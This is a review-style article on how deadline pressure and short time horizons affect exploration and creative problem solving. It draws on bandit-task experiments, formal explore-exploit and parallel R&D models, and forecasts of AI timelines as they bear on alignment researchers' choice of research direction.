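# Psychological effects of deadline pressure on exploration and creative problem solving

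## Deadlines, exploration and creativity: the concepts and the question

Psychologists, economists and organisational researchers study how people choose and think when time is short, or when they believe it is. The usual suspicion is that people then search less widely among their options and think less originally. Either change can do harm, but neither is always a mistake. For example, an employee who leaves a firm on Friday has little reason to learn its new filing system on Thursday. The two questions are whether people who believe time is short do change in these ways, and when the changes are mistakes.

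The question has practical importance in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Some people in the field expect AI to match expert human work within a few years, and they have to decide whether slow or speculative work is still worth starting.

### Exploration and exploitation

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, begin with a couple choosing between their favourite restaurant and a new one they know nothing about. Going to the favourite is exploitation, which means using the option that currently looks best. Going to the new one is exploration, which means trying an option of uncertain value in order to learn about it. The new restaurant will probably disappoint them, since they already prefer their favourite to many others. But if it turns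 out to be better, they can keep going back, and those later dinners make the risk worth taking. A couple who leave town tomorrow can't go back. Their time horizon, the time left to benefit from a choice, is too short for them to use what they learn.

People explore in two ways, which Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, explain with a menu. Directed exploration means choosing an option because it is uncertain and so informative: the diner orders the dish never tried before. Random exploration means trying other options through added randomness in choice, with no thought for what they might teach. Wang and Wilson put both into one equation for a choice between a left-hand and a right-hand option:

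ΔQ = ΔR + A·ΔI + b + n

Here ΔR is the difference between the average rewards a person has seen from the two options. ΔI is +1 if the right-hand option would give more information, −1 if the left-hand one would, and 0 if they would give the same amount. A is the extra value the person places on information, b is a habitual preference for one side, and n is noise. The person picks the right-hand option when ΔQ is above zero. A larger A means more directed exploration, and a wider spread of n means more random exploration. Time pressure may affect the two differently. Directed exploration requires a person to keep track of what is uncertain, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this may take more mental work than choosing with more variety.

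### Five things called time pressure

Time pressure, in its strict sense, is having less time than a task needs, or feeling that one does. Pressure imposed by a clock or a manager and the feeling of pressure can each occur without the other. For example, an experimenter could give two groups the same two seconds per choice and tell only one of them that two seconds is usually too few. Scholars often use several terms for the feeling of time shortage interchangeably, according to *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the Chronic Time Pressure Inventory* (2023). The phrase "time pressure" is also used for situations in which nobody is in a hurry. Five of its meanings need to be separated because different kinds of study test them.

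The narrowest kind of deadline limits the seconds allowed for a single decision, and is studied in laboratory experiments on choice. Wu and colleagues gave 99 online participants either 400 milliseconds or unlimited time for each choice in a simple reward game, and a late answer earned nothing. Every round had 20 choices in both conditions, so the conditions differed in time per choice but had the same horizon. Experiments like this are more relevant to how much thinking fits into a choice than to whether a two-year project is worth starting.

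A deadline for a whole task is closer to what most people mean by deadline pressure. Some researchers give participants a few minutes for a creative exercise, while others use diaries and surveys to follow people at work. Unlike participants who have 400 milliseconds, employees can decide what to drop. They may stop reading outside their field, for instance, and still finish the report. In *A New Perspective on Time Pressure and Creativity*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2023) define time pressure as insufficient time to complete one's tasks. They collected data from 203 employees and their supervisors, and they describe earlier research on such pressure as contradictory. Creativity fell as time pressure rose in some studies, rose with it in others, and peaked at a moderate level in a third group. Surveys also leave open whether time pressure affects creativity or the reverse, since a creative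 employee may attract more work.

People can also feel chronically rushed without any particular deadline. Denovan, Dagnall and Drinkwater (2024), in *The Chronic Time Pressure Inventory*, examined a questionnaire that measures this feeling with 13 statements, such as "There aren't enough hours in the day", which people rate from 1 to 5. The inventory is meant to separate knowing that time is short from feeling harried by it, a valuable distinction that it captures poorly. In a sample of 398 people, only three of the eight statements meant to measure awareness of shortage clearly did so once the analysis allowed for a general sense of pressure. Total scores correlated with perceived stress (0.51) but had no detectable relation to openness, the personality trait that covers breadth and originality of mind. Other researchers ask a single question about feeling rushed, or have people record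 their hours in a time diary. No measure of felt time pressure has become an accepted standard, according to *Differential Associations Between Individual Time Poverty and Smoking Behavior* (2025).

People can also have a short horizon without being hurried. Wang and Wilson told players of a choice game that they had either one free choice left or six, and the players explored more when they had six. Players of another choice game, in *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* (2026), also explored more when their horizon was longer. Psychologists of ageing have studied horizons measured in years of life. Their socioemotional selectivity theory holds that people who see a long future ahead tend to explore, while people who see a short one turn to what is already meaningful to them. *Future Time Perspective in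 the Work Context* (2017), a review of quantitative studies, found that workers who see their future as open-ended report stronger motives to grow.

In *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, Jiang and Carstensen (2023) used the pandemic to test the theory. They asked Americans to imagine half an hour of free time "with no pressing commitment" and to choose one person to chat with online from a relative they had not seen recently, a new acquaintance, and the author of a book they had read. In two surveys at the first peak of the pandemic, 66% and 65% of adults aged 18 to 35 chose the relative, and the difference between them and older adults was not statistically significant. In two surveys after vaccines arrived, 58% and 51% of the younger group chose the relative, compared with 73% and 71% of people aged 60 or over. Jiang and Carstensen's interpretation is that the threat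 of death had made the future seem short to young people as well. This is plausible, but lockdown had also frightened people and cut them off from their families, and either could have made a relative more appealing. Choosing between family and strangers is also quite different from making a decision about research.

The fifth meaning is a state of mind. Scarcity theory proposes that having too little of something, such as time, captures people's attention, so they focus on the pressing need and neglect other things. Psychologists test this idea with laboratory games in which some players receive less than others.

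### How researchers measure creativity

Creativity is the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and useful, a definition that *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* (Carolus, Koch and Feng, 2025) describes as widely accepted. No single test captures creativity.

The most familiar tests measure divergent thinking, the production of many different answers to an open question. In the alternate uses task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as using a kitchen knife as a mirror (*Decomposing the True Score Variance in Rated Responses to Divergent Thinking-Tasks*, 2024). Scorers count the answers (fluency) and assess their variety (flexibility) and rarity (originality). The scores are not independent, because someone who gives more answers has more chances to hit on a rare one. Time limits also affect the scores directly. Carolus and colleagues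 criticise an earlier comparison of people with chatbots for allowing 30 seconds per object, when two to three minutes is usual. They allowed two minutes in their modified version of the test, because a slow typist with excellent ideas would do badly in 30 seconds.

Insight problems, by contrast, have a correct answer that is hard to see. *Systematic research is needed on the potential effects of lifelong technology experience* (2024) uses the example of matchstick arithmetic, in which the solver must move one match to make a false equation true. People tend to get stuck until they start seeing the numerals as sticks. In a related test, the remote associates task, people are given three words, such as "dream", "break" and "light", and must find a fourth that goes with all of them ("day"). A deadline might make insight problems harder to solve by leaving no time for incubation, which means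 setting a problem aside and returning to it later.

To measure creativity in real work, researchers often ask experts to rate a finished product or supervisors to rate their staff. Supervisors know the work at first hand, but they also know whether it arrived on time and may find it hard to judge its creativity separately. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish radical creativity, meaning unconventional and groundbreaking ideas, from incremental creativity, meaning small practical improvements to existing ways of working. Studies of scientists and inventors can instead count patents, papers and the later works that cite them. These counts reflect output over years, but citation counts are higher for work in crowded fields, where more people can cite it, and slow to reflect the value of an idea that was ahead of its time.

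Carolus and colleagues note that results on different measures of creativity do not correlate strongly, and that researchers cannot easily substitute one measure for another. A finding that people list fewer uses for a brick under time pressure is therefore weak evidence about whether a scientist under time pressure will abandon an unusual research direction. A research direction here means a sustained line of work on one problem or approach that outlasts any single project.

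### Justified response or distortion

A person who explores less when time is short may be responding correctly to having less time to use what they find. But the pressure may also be distorting the choice, so that they explore less even though exploring would still be worthwhile. When a scientist drops a speculative project for a safer one, for example, a colleague cannot tell from the decision alone whether the scientist weighed the projects' prospects or acted out of fear.

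Researchers can test whether urgency distorts people's choices by adding urgency without changing the payoffs. In the five experiments of *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), people became more likely to choose a task with an objectively lower payoff when it seemed urgent for a spurious reason, such as an illusion that it was about to expire. The experiments controlled for sensible reasons to do urgent tasks first, such as that their rewards may be more certain. The smaller payoff is worse however short the time horizon, so the shift towards it is a distortion. But this finding concerns how people prioritize known options, and leaves open whether false urgency also stops them from trying unknown ones.

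The experiment by Wu and colleagues tests exploration directly but is harder to interpret. Hurried participants chose uncertain options less often and earned less, although they had just as many choices ahead of them as before. Wu and colleagues call this apparent distortion potentially "resource-rational", meaning that it may make the best use of limited mental resources. Weighing uncertainty takes time, and a person with 400 milliseconds may do best with a simpler rule. The lower earnings do not refute this, because the change was a mistake only if the same person, in the same hurry, could have earned more by exploring more. This defence is much less convincing for someone choosing a research direction, who can usually spare a week to think about it.

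When the experimenter sets the horizon, researchers can sometimes calculate how much exploration would be worthwhile and compare that with what people do. Wang and Wilson caution that the best strategy is impractical to compute in most cases, so the benchmark is approximate outside simple games, and nobody can calculate it for a scientist's career.

In working life the evidence has to be less direct. If two researchers expect the same horizon but one feels far more rushed and explores far less, the horizon cannot explain the difference, and pressure is a plausible cause. If researchers revise their forecasts and adjust their exploration to match, without feeling any more or less rushed, the justified reading becomes more plausible. Evidence that people under pressure cut corners where the horizon is irrelevant, for example by skipping a one-day check on a result they will need next month,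 would also suggest that pressure matters.

People can explore too little because they panic, but also because they respond sensibly to a wrong forecast. In the second case, they need a better forecast, and a calmer office would not help.

### AI timelines as a deadline

A person's AI timelines are their beliefs about when AI will be able to do most or all expert cognitive work. "Short" timelines put this within about five years. The date matters to alignment researchers because methods for controlling such systems are most useful if they exist before the systems do, and because AI may by then be doing the research itself.

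AI forecasts from late 2026 differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has among the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on the group's behalf on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to a summary by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

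Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is at the long end of the forecasts, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The 2027 date is for automating AI research, a smaller feat than automating everything, so the two dates are not directly comparable. The same debate offers a fairer comparison. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Even Erdil takes seriously both a horizon of about two years and one of well over a decade.

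Few studies of deadlines involve anything like the arrival of advanced AI, which has no set date and may be one year away or more than fourteen. A participant given 400 milliseconds knows the limit and learns immediately if they miss it. An employee's deadline has a date, and usually a manager who could extend it. The estimates for AI also change. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 after about three months. The November forecast for AI researchers was another jump, since less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds of that milestone before 2029. Human decisions can move the date itself, so the forecasters attach a condition about slowdowns. There may also be no single date. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*,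 argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, in which case the value of human research would decline gradually.

A belief about AI timelines is mainly a belief about how much time is left. It may justify dropping a ten-year project, but it gives no one a reason to rush through a particular afternoon's work. A researcher who holds it may well feel rushed anyway, or set private deadlines that the forecast does not require, and either could distort their thinking.

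## Formal models: how much exploration a short horizon justifies

Economists and statisticians work out how much exploration a short horizon justifies using models in which the person choosing is never tired, frightened or distracted. Real people may reduce exploration more than these models justify.

As with the couple choosing a restaurant, exploring is worthwhile only if the untried option could be better and later rewards matter. *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds* adds a third condition, which is that the person can learn which option is better quickly enough to waste little on the search.

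### A break-even calculation

Suppose a researcher has a known direction that yields 0.6 units of useful results per period. An untried direction has a 0.3 chance of working. If it works, it yields 1 unit per period, and otherwise it yields nothing. The researcher can find out whether it works only by working on it for k periods. They then stay with it if it does and go back to the known direction if it doesn't.

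During the test the researcher expects 0.3 per period instead of 0.6. Afterwards they expect 0.72 per period, because they have a 0.3 chance of earning 1 and a 0.7 chance of earning 0.6. Over a horizon of N periods, the totals are:

Testing: 0.3k + 0.72(N − k) = 0.72N − 0.42k

Staying: 0.6N

Testing has the higher total only if N is greater than 3.5k. The results for a test that takes one period are:

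| Horizon in periods | Test first | Stay | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.80 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 2.40 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 6.00 | 0.78 |

If the test takes six months, the break-even horizon is 21 months. A researcher with 18 months left should therefore not try the new direction, while a colleague with five years should, even if they agree completely about its prospects. The break-even horizon is proportional to the length of the test, so a short horizon is more a reason to avoid slow tests than to avoid unusual ideas. If a one-month pilot could give the same answer, the break-even horizon would be only three and a half months, well within the 18 months the first researcher has left.

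Few people know their horizon exactly. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is 12 months and a one-third chance that it is 60. A six-month test loses 1.08 units in the short case and gains 4.68 in the long one, for an average gain of 0.84. The test is worth running even though it loses under the most likely horizon. Someone who plans only for the most likely date will explore too little, at least if a month's results are worth the same in both cases.

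### Ten researchers who share results

Suppose ten researchers are all working on the known direction, and one of them spends a single period testing the new one. The group loses 0.3 units during the test. All ten then learn the result, and each expects to gain 0.12 units in every remaining period. Over a horizon of N periods, the group's total expected gain is 1.2(N − 1) − 0.3, which is 0.9 when N is 2. A lone researcher needed a horizon of at least four whole periods for the test to be worthwhile. If the test takes six months, sharing the result lowers the break-even horizon from 21 months to seven and a half.

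A horizon too short to justify exploration by one person may therefore be long enough to justify it for a field. But even a very large field gains nothing from a test that ends after the deadline. The calculation also assumes that all ten can switch directions without any loss and do equally well in the new one, which is optimistic for specialists.

Medical statisticians have a similar concept, the patient horizon, which is the number of patients inside and outside a trial who will benefit from its conclusions. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* contrasts coronary artery disease, where nearly all of these patients are outside the trial, with a rare childhood cancer, where many are in it. The overriding aim of a heart disease trial is to learn as much as possible, whereas in the cancer trial the participants' own outcomes make up a much larger share of the total benefit to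 patients.

However, any loss from the test falls entirely on the researcher who runs it. With two periods left, the tester expects 1.02 units instead of 1.2, while the other nine each expect to gain 0.12. Even with four periods left, when a person working alone would do better by testing, each researcher would prefer somebody else to do it, because the tester expects 2.46 units and a colleague who waits for the answer expects 2.76.

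Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analysed a game with this structure in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. They found that when players base their choices only on their current beliefs about the risky option, free-riding leads them to experiment less than is efficient. So a field may explore too little even if no one in it panics or miscalculates. Funders can change the tester's incentives, and Gustavo Manso studied a related problem in his model of how to reward innovation.

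Secrecy can have the opposite effect. In the two-player game in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025), each player sees what the other tries but not the result. When one player keeps trying the risky option, the other becomes more hopeful, because the first may have succeeded with it, and tries it too. This gives both players a reason to experiment that they would not have if results were public. When neither player randomises, they experiment at least as much in total as is best for the pair, and at most twice as much. Research groups that publish their successes but not their failures are somewhere between this game and one with public results, so it is hard to predict whether they will test too little or too much.

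Researchers may also be able to divide a test among themselves. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied players who cooperate to find a nearly best option. If the players can pool their results only once, the speed-up is the square root of their number, so nine players learn three times as fast as one. With more communication, they can approach nine times the speed. In the best case, a six-month test would then take under three weeks. But this applies to tests made of many small, separate trials, and a proof or a long experiment may be harder to divide.

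### Parallel efforts

A group can also test several directions at once. The economist Richard Nelson analysed this strategy at RAND, a research organisation studying the US Air Force's development policies. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he found parallel projects most clearly justified when the technical advance sought is large, there is considerable uncertainty about which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

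Nelson gave a worked example in a 1961 paper, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells. The air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that a design proves good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Finishing a poor design takes $100 million and 50 months. The air force finishes one good design if it has found any, and otherwise a poor one. Nelson's assumptions give these averages:

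| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one. After that, each extra prototype saves time but costs money, so the best number depends on how urgently the air force needs the aircraft. It is three if a month's delay costs $1 million and five if it costs $5 million. Urgency here justifies trying more designs at once, whereas it gave the lone researcher a reason to try nothing new.

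Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of testing designs one after another. The air force could build one prototype and, if it is poor, try a different design, making up to three attempts in all. The expected cost would fall to $80.4 million, less than for any number of parallel prototypes, but the expected time would rise to 65.7 months. Testing in sequence also lets people learn from each failure before they design the next test. According to *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, the main trade-off is that parallel testing is faster but requires more tests because it gives up that learning.

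A shorter horizon can therefore affect how a group explores more than whether it explores. A group with plenty of time can try approaches one after another and stop when one works, but a group with little time has to try several at once and accept that some of the work will be redundant. The American atomic bomb programme did this when it initially backed five ways of producing fissile material.

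The group is still less likely to succeed when time is short. Scherer calculates how many tests to run when each has a 1% chance of success. For one level of benefits, the most profitable plan with a single round is to run 108 tests, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If there is time for two rounds, the most profitable plan allows up to 174 tests, and the chance rises to 83%.

These calculations treat the projects as independent. Scherer points out that the average payoff is lower if one organisation runs them all and favours the same broad approaches. A field whose members were trained together and read the same papers could have this problem even without common management, because many of them may be working on near-copies of one idea.

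### Ambiguous tests and results that count only at the end

Unlike the test in the break-even example, real tests often leave doubt, so the researcher must decide how long to keep testing. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) solved this problem for clinical trials, where one patient's recovery is weak evidence about a treatment. In one example, there are 100 patients, half of patients recover on the standard treatment, and every success rate for the new treatment is equally likely beforehand. The best plan is to try the new treatment on 9 patients and then give the other 91 whichever treatment looks better.

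The best trial size grows roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients would justify a trial only about twice as large. For research, this means that a shorter horizon justifies less testing in total, but testing should take up a larger share of the remaining time. The horizon may also be uncertain, with a constant chance at each step that a better treatment will arrive and make the old comparison irrelevant. In that case the same rule holds, using the expected number of patients instead of the known number.

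The break-even example also assumes that every period's results count. If they add up, it doesn't matter whether the researcher gets them along the way or only at the deadline. But sometimes only the option in use at the end matters. Suppose a company will adopt one safety method on a fixed date, and nobody benefits from any method before then. The output lost during testing then doesn't matter. The expected value of the final choice is 0.72 with a test and 0.6 without one, so testing is worthwhile whenever it can finish in time. For a six-month test, the break-even horizon falls from 21 months to just over six.

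Computer scientists call this kind of problem pure exploration. In *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008), a person tries out the options and then recommends one, and only the quality of the recommendation counts. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a proof that this aim is fundamentally different from earning as much as possible along the way. A strategy that loses very little along the way can't also make the chance and size of a final mistake arbitrarily small. Whether a researcher is exploring too little therefore depends on which aim they have. Alignment research probably involves both, since some results are useful immediately and others matter only if they are ready when a particular system arrives.

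A new direction may also take time to become productive. *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (Li, 2026) studies options whose payoff grows as a person works on them. One good strategy is to pick about the square root of the total number of options at random and divide half the time equally among them. The person then spends the other half on whichever has the highest payoff so far. With 16 directions and 24 months, this means three months on each of four directions and then a year on the best. With eight months, it means one month on each of four directions and then four months on the best. The shorter horizon reduces the length of each trial but not the number of trials. This strategy protects against the worst case, but a researcher who already knows a lot about the options could do better.

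### Doing and thinking

The models so far give little guidance on when to explore. In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, Carnehl and Schneider (2022) address this question by modeling a person who must solve one problem by a deadline. Their main example is an entrepreneur who needs to reach a milestone before the money runs out. At each moment, the entrepreneur can work on an initial idea ("doing") or look for an alternative ("thinking").

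Doing is quick but risky. The initial idea is sound with probability p̄. If it is sound, a solution worth B arrives at an average rate of λ per unit of time, and if it is unsound, no solution ever comes from it. The longer the person works on it without success, the less they believe in it. After an amount of time A spent doing, their confidence is:

p = p̄e^(−λA) / (p̄e^(−λA) + 1 − p̄)

Thinking is more dependable but takes two steps. Progress arrives at a known rate μ, and the person must then convert it into a solution, for example by building the product that customer research has pointed to. The value of progress, V(τ), is zero at the deadline and rises with the time remaining, τ, by smaller and smaller amounts. Both kinds of work cost c per unit of time, and the prize is large enough that the person never gives up early.

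In several of their illustrations, Carnehl and Schneider set p̄ and λ to 0.75, and set the rates of finding an alternative and converting it to 1 each. If the unit of time is a year, a sound initial idea takes 16 months on average to produce a solution. Finding an alternative takes a year on average, and converting it takes another. Confidence in the initial idea falls from 75% to 59% after one fruitless year of doing, and to 40% after two.

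The baseline for judging the deadline's effect is a model without one. In that model, a person who is confident enough in the initial idea starts by doing, which may save effort. Once failure lowers their confidence to a certain level, they switch to thinking and never go back. With the numbers above, they switch after about six and a half months, when their confidence has fallen to two-thirds.

They then restore the deadline and remove the cost of effort, while assuming that progress is as valuable as a direct solution if there is unlimited time to convert it. This reverses the order. The person now starts with thinking, because an alternative found early leaves plenty of time for conversion. Once too little time remains to convert anything new, the person turns to the initial idea, which could still produce a solution at once. With the same rates, this switch happens when about 13 months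 remain. A person who starts with less time than that never does any thinking.

With both a deadline and a cost of effort, the best order can be doing, thinking and doing again if the initial idea is promising and the deadline is fairly distant. The person tries the idea in the hope of finishing early, looks for an alternative when it fails, and returns to it when time runs short. Carnehl and Schneider call the last stage a Hail Mary, after the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. Going back to the idea that failed earlier is then the best use of the time left, though an observer might well take it for panic.

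### False starts and tighter deadlines

Carnehl and Schneider use the early period of doing to explain false starts, in which entrepreneurs act on their first idea and put off exploring alternatives until they have little time left to use them. They cite Sunil Nagaraj, founder of the startup Triangulate, who admitted rushing to launch its platform instead of researching whether customers needed it.

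In a version of the model where a converted alternative is worth as much as the original solution, they prove that moving all the doing to the end raises the chance of success by the deadline. Suppose the rates above apply to a person who has four years and works on converting any alternative as soon as they find one. If they plan one year of doing, two of thinking and a final year of doing, their chance of success is 88%. If they plan two years of thinking followed by two of doing, it is 91%. But thinking first lowers their chance of a solution within the first year from 40% to 26%.

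In this model, a person who makes a false start accepts a slightly lower chance of success in return for a better chance of finishing early and saving effort, so the false start is not a mistake for them. It is a loss for a funder who doesn't do the work and cares only whether the problem gets solved. The same may be true of a society that needs a solution by a certain date.

A tighter deadline can make people think earlier. People with a lot of time can gamble on the initial idea because they can still look for an alternative if it fails. With less time, a failed gamble is harder to recover from, so they may start by thinking. Carnehl and Schneider suggest that an investor who wants a more thorough approach might deliberately set a deadline shorter than their own horizon.

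A tighter deadline helps only within limits. If it is too tight, the person goes straight to the Hail Mary. Someone very confident in the initial idea starts with it whatever the deadline, and someone with little confidence in it would not have made a false start anyway. When a tighter deadline does help, it is because the person thinks earlier. The total time they plan to spend thinking stays the same or shrinks.

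The deadline in the model has a known date, unlike the arrival of advanced AI. Carnehl and Schneider report that their main result also holds when the deadline is random, provided it becomes increasingly likely as time passes. The model's assumption that conversion is reasonably fast is more restrictive. When conversion is slow, the best plan may involve two separate periods of thinking. The model also assumes that the person knows all the rates in advance, which few researchers do when they start a new direction.

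Carnehl and Schneider's model leads to a testable prediction about scientists. In fields where finding and converting an alternative is fast enough, they expect researchers with an intermediate number of years before their tenure decision to take longer, on average, to meet the requirements than those with less or more time. Researchers with little time succeed quickly or drop out. Those with a lot of time start by trying to publish the work they already have, and some succeed early. Those in between branch out from the start, which is slower.

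## Experiments on search and choice under time limits

The models show how much someone who can do the calculation should explore when the horizon is short. To study what people actually do, psychologists and economists often use the bandit task, a game named after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. The player chooses among several machines, each with its own average payoff, which is unknown to the player at first. Every pull earns some points and gives the player a little information about that machine. Payouts vary from pull to pull, so one bad result doesn't prove that a machine is bad. The player repeatedly faces the same dilemma as the couple choosing a restaurant.

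An experimenter can give players less time for each pull while keeping the number of pulls the same, or cut the number of pulls and let players think for as long as they like. Only cutting the number of pulls shortens the horizon and makes information less valuable. If people also explore less when they only have to choose faster, a shorter horizon can't explain that decrease.

### Less time for each choice

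In the experiment with the 400-millisecond limit, Wu and colleagues had each participant play 40 rounds, choosing among four options. Half the rounds had the time limit, which was the only difference between the two conditions. The options usually differed in average payoff, but in a quarter of the rounds all four had the same average and differed only in how widely their payoffs varied.

An earlier analysis of the same data, *Under pressure* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), put the standardised drop in earnings at 0.3, which psychologists usually call small. Hurried participants also repeated their previous choice more often, with an odds ratio of 1.40, so someone who repeated half of their choices with unlimited time would repeat about 58% of them under the limit. Their choices also became less varied, but this effect was less clear. Entropy, which is highest when a player uses all four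 options equally, fell by an estimated 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.23.

People's preference for uncertain options changed most clearly in the rounds where all options had the same average payoff. The odds of choosing the most variable option in those rounds were 1.44 times as high with unlimited time as with 400 milliseconds. Exploring could not have raised average earnings there, though players couldn't have known that at the start.

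To separate the possible causes, Wu and colleagues gave each option a score:

Q = α(m + βs) + γd

Here m is the reward a player should expect from the option after the payouts so far, and s is the uncertainty about that estimate. The term d is 1 for the option the player chose last time and 0 for the others. The higher an option's score, the more likely the player is to choose it. Wu and colleagues then estimated the three weights from people's choices:

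| Weight | Unlimited time | 400 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| α: how closely choices follow reward and uncertainty | 9.21 | 7.31 |
| β: extra value placed on uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| γ: tendency to repeat the last choice | 1.58 | 1.91 |

The fall in β means that players did less directed exploration. With unlimited time, they tended to try uncertain options around the third choice of a round and then explored less. Under the limit, this early exploration almost disappeared. The fall in α means that hurried players were more willing to repeat an option that had just given a poor reward. The model counts this as more random exploration, but that label is misleading here because the players weren't trying a wider range of options.

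Response times support Wu and colleagues' view that hurried people shift to strategies that take less mental work. Players chose more slowly when uncertain about the options and faster when they expected a high reward. Someone with 400 milliseconds can therefore save time by ignoring uncertainty, and can save even more by pressing the same key again. In an experiment described in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, people likewise used simpler rules for choosing when they had one second to respond instead of two. In the mathematical model of *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), a higher penalty on thinking reduces exploration driven by uncertainty, regardless of the horizon.

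A strategy that takes less mental effort may not be worth the lost earnings. Among the hurried participants, those who placed more value on uncertainty earned more, so perhaps the others explored too little. But the people who kept exploring may have been faster thinkers, in which case the others could not have copied them.

In the 2019 analysis, hurried people avoided uncertain options outright. In the later analysis, they still favoured such options, but less strongly. One difference is that the later model has a separate term for repetition. Without that term, a player who keeps choosing a familiar option by pressing the same key out of habit can appear to dislike uncertainty. The safer conclusion is that time pressure weakens people's interest in uncertain options.

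Earlier experiments conflict more seriously. Wu and colleagues review several in which limits seemed to increase exploration. People and monkeys under time pressure became more eager to choose uncertain options, and people under mental load chose less consistently and picked the best-paying option less often. In other experiments, hurried people repeated old choices more. They also preferred a known payoff to an uncertain one when they stood to gain, but preferred the uncertain one when they stood to lose. Players in the 2022 experiment could only gain, so its results may not apply to people who are trying to avoid a loss.

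Wu and colleagues suggest that people respond to time limits in different ways. Some decide faster, on less evidence, and so sometimes choose options they would otherwise have ignored. Others repeat what they did before. The findings may also conflict partly because some researchers count any inconsistent choice as exploration, even if the person learns nothing from it. The evidence that directed exploration falls is more consistent. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* lists three bandit studies, besides that of Wu and colleagues, in which people explored less under time pressure or mental load.

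### Fewer choices left

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, varied the horizon, meaning the number of free choices a player had, without pressing players to choose quickly. Their horizon task has become a standard way to measure exploration. Thirty-one students each played 320 short games with two slot machines. The experimenters dictated the first four pulls of every game, either two on each machine or one on one machine and three on the other. The player then had either one free choice or six, and could see on the screen how many remained.

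In ordinary bandit games, players soon favour the machine that pays better, so the one they know less about usually also looks worse. This makes it hard to tell whether they chose a machine for information or for reward. In the horizon task, experimenters avoid this problem by dictating the first pulls to control how much a player knows about each machine before the first free choice, and they analyse only that choice.

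Players had no use for more information when they had only one choice left, and they sought it less than in the longer games. In the longer games, they chose the less familiar machine half of the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 100. Of the 30 people in the analysis, 25 placed more value on information in the longer games, and 28 chose more randomly.

People therefore cut directed exploration when fewer choices remain, as the models recommend, and they cut random exploration as well. If anything, the students still explored too much. Wilson and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy and found that the students valued information somewhat more than it was worth. Their choices also always contained some randomness, which the best strategy does not use.

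Later experiments also found that people explore more when they have more choices left. In *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, people with more choices ahead of them picked the option with the best record less often and options they knew little about more often. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, young people picked either one apple or six from a choice of trees. They preferred less familiar trees when they had six picks, and the size of this shift did not differ detectably between age groups. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links people's directed exploration to how heavily they discount future rewards, which makes sense if people explore deliberately for later payoffs.

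The horizon task is a weak test of whether people explore enough when the stakes are high. The students in Wilson and colleagues' study played for points and received course credit for taking part, so a poor choice had little consequence for them.

Exploration fell in both kinds of experiment, but information became less useful only in Wilson and colleagues' games. A real deadline often reduces both the number of choices left and the time for each one, and neither kind of experiment shows how these two effects combine.

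### Avoiding uncertainty without a clock

People sometimes avoid the unfamiliar even without time pressure. The experiment in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* had 194 participants and no time limit. Players saw four tables, each with two decks of cards in different mixtures of two colours, and had to learn which deck on each table contained more of a given colour. On each turn, they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. They earned nothing at this stage, but a later test paid 25 cents for each correct answer. The test could come at any moment after the first ten turns.

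Players usually chose the table they were less certain about, which is the better way to learn. But on about a fifth of the turns, they knew so little about both tables that they chose the more familiar one. They gained information more slowly this way, but the choice was associated with faster decisions and didn't measurably harm what they learned. The researchers interpret it as a way to save mental effort. A person who knows almost nothing about two problems may find it easier to learn about one of them first.

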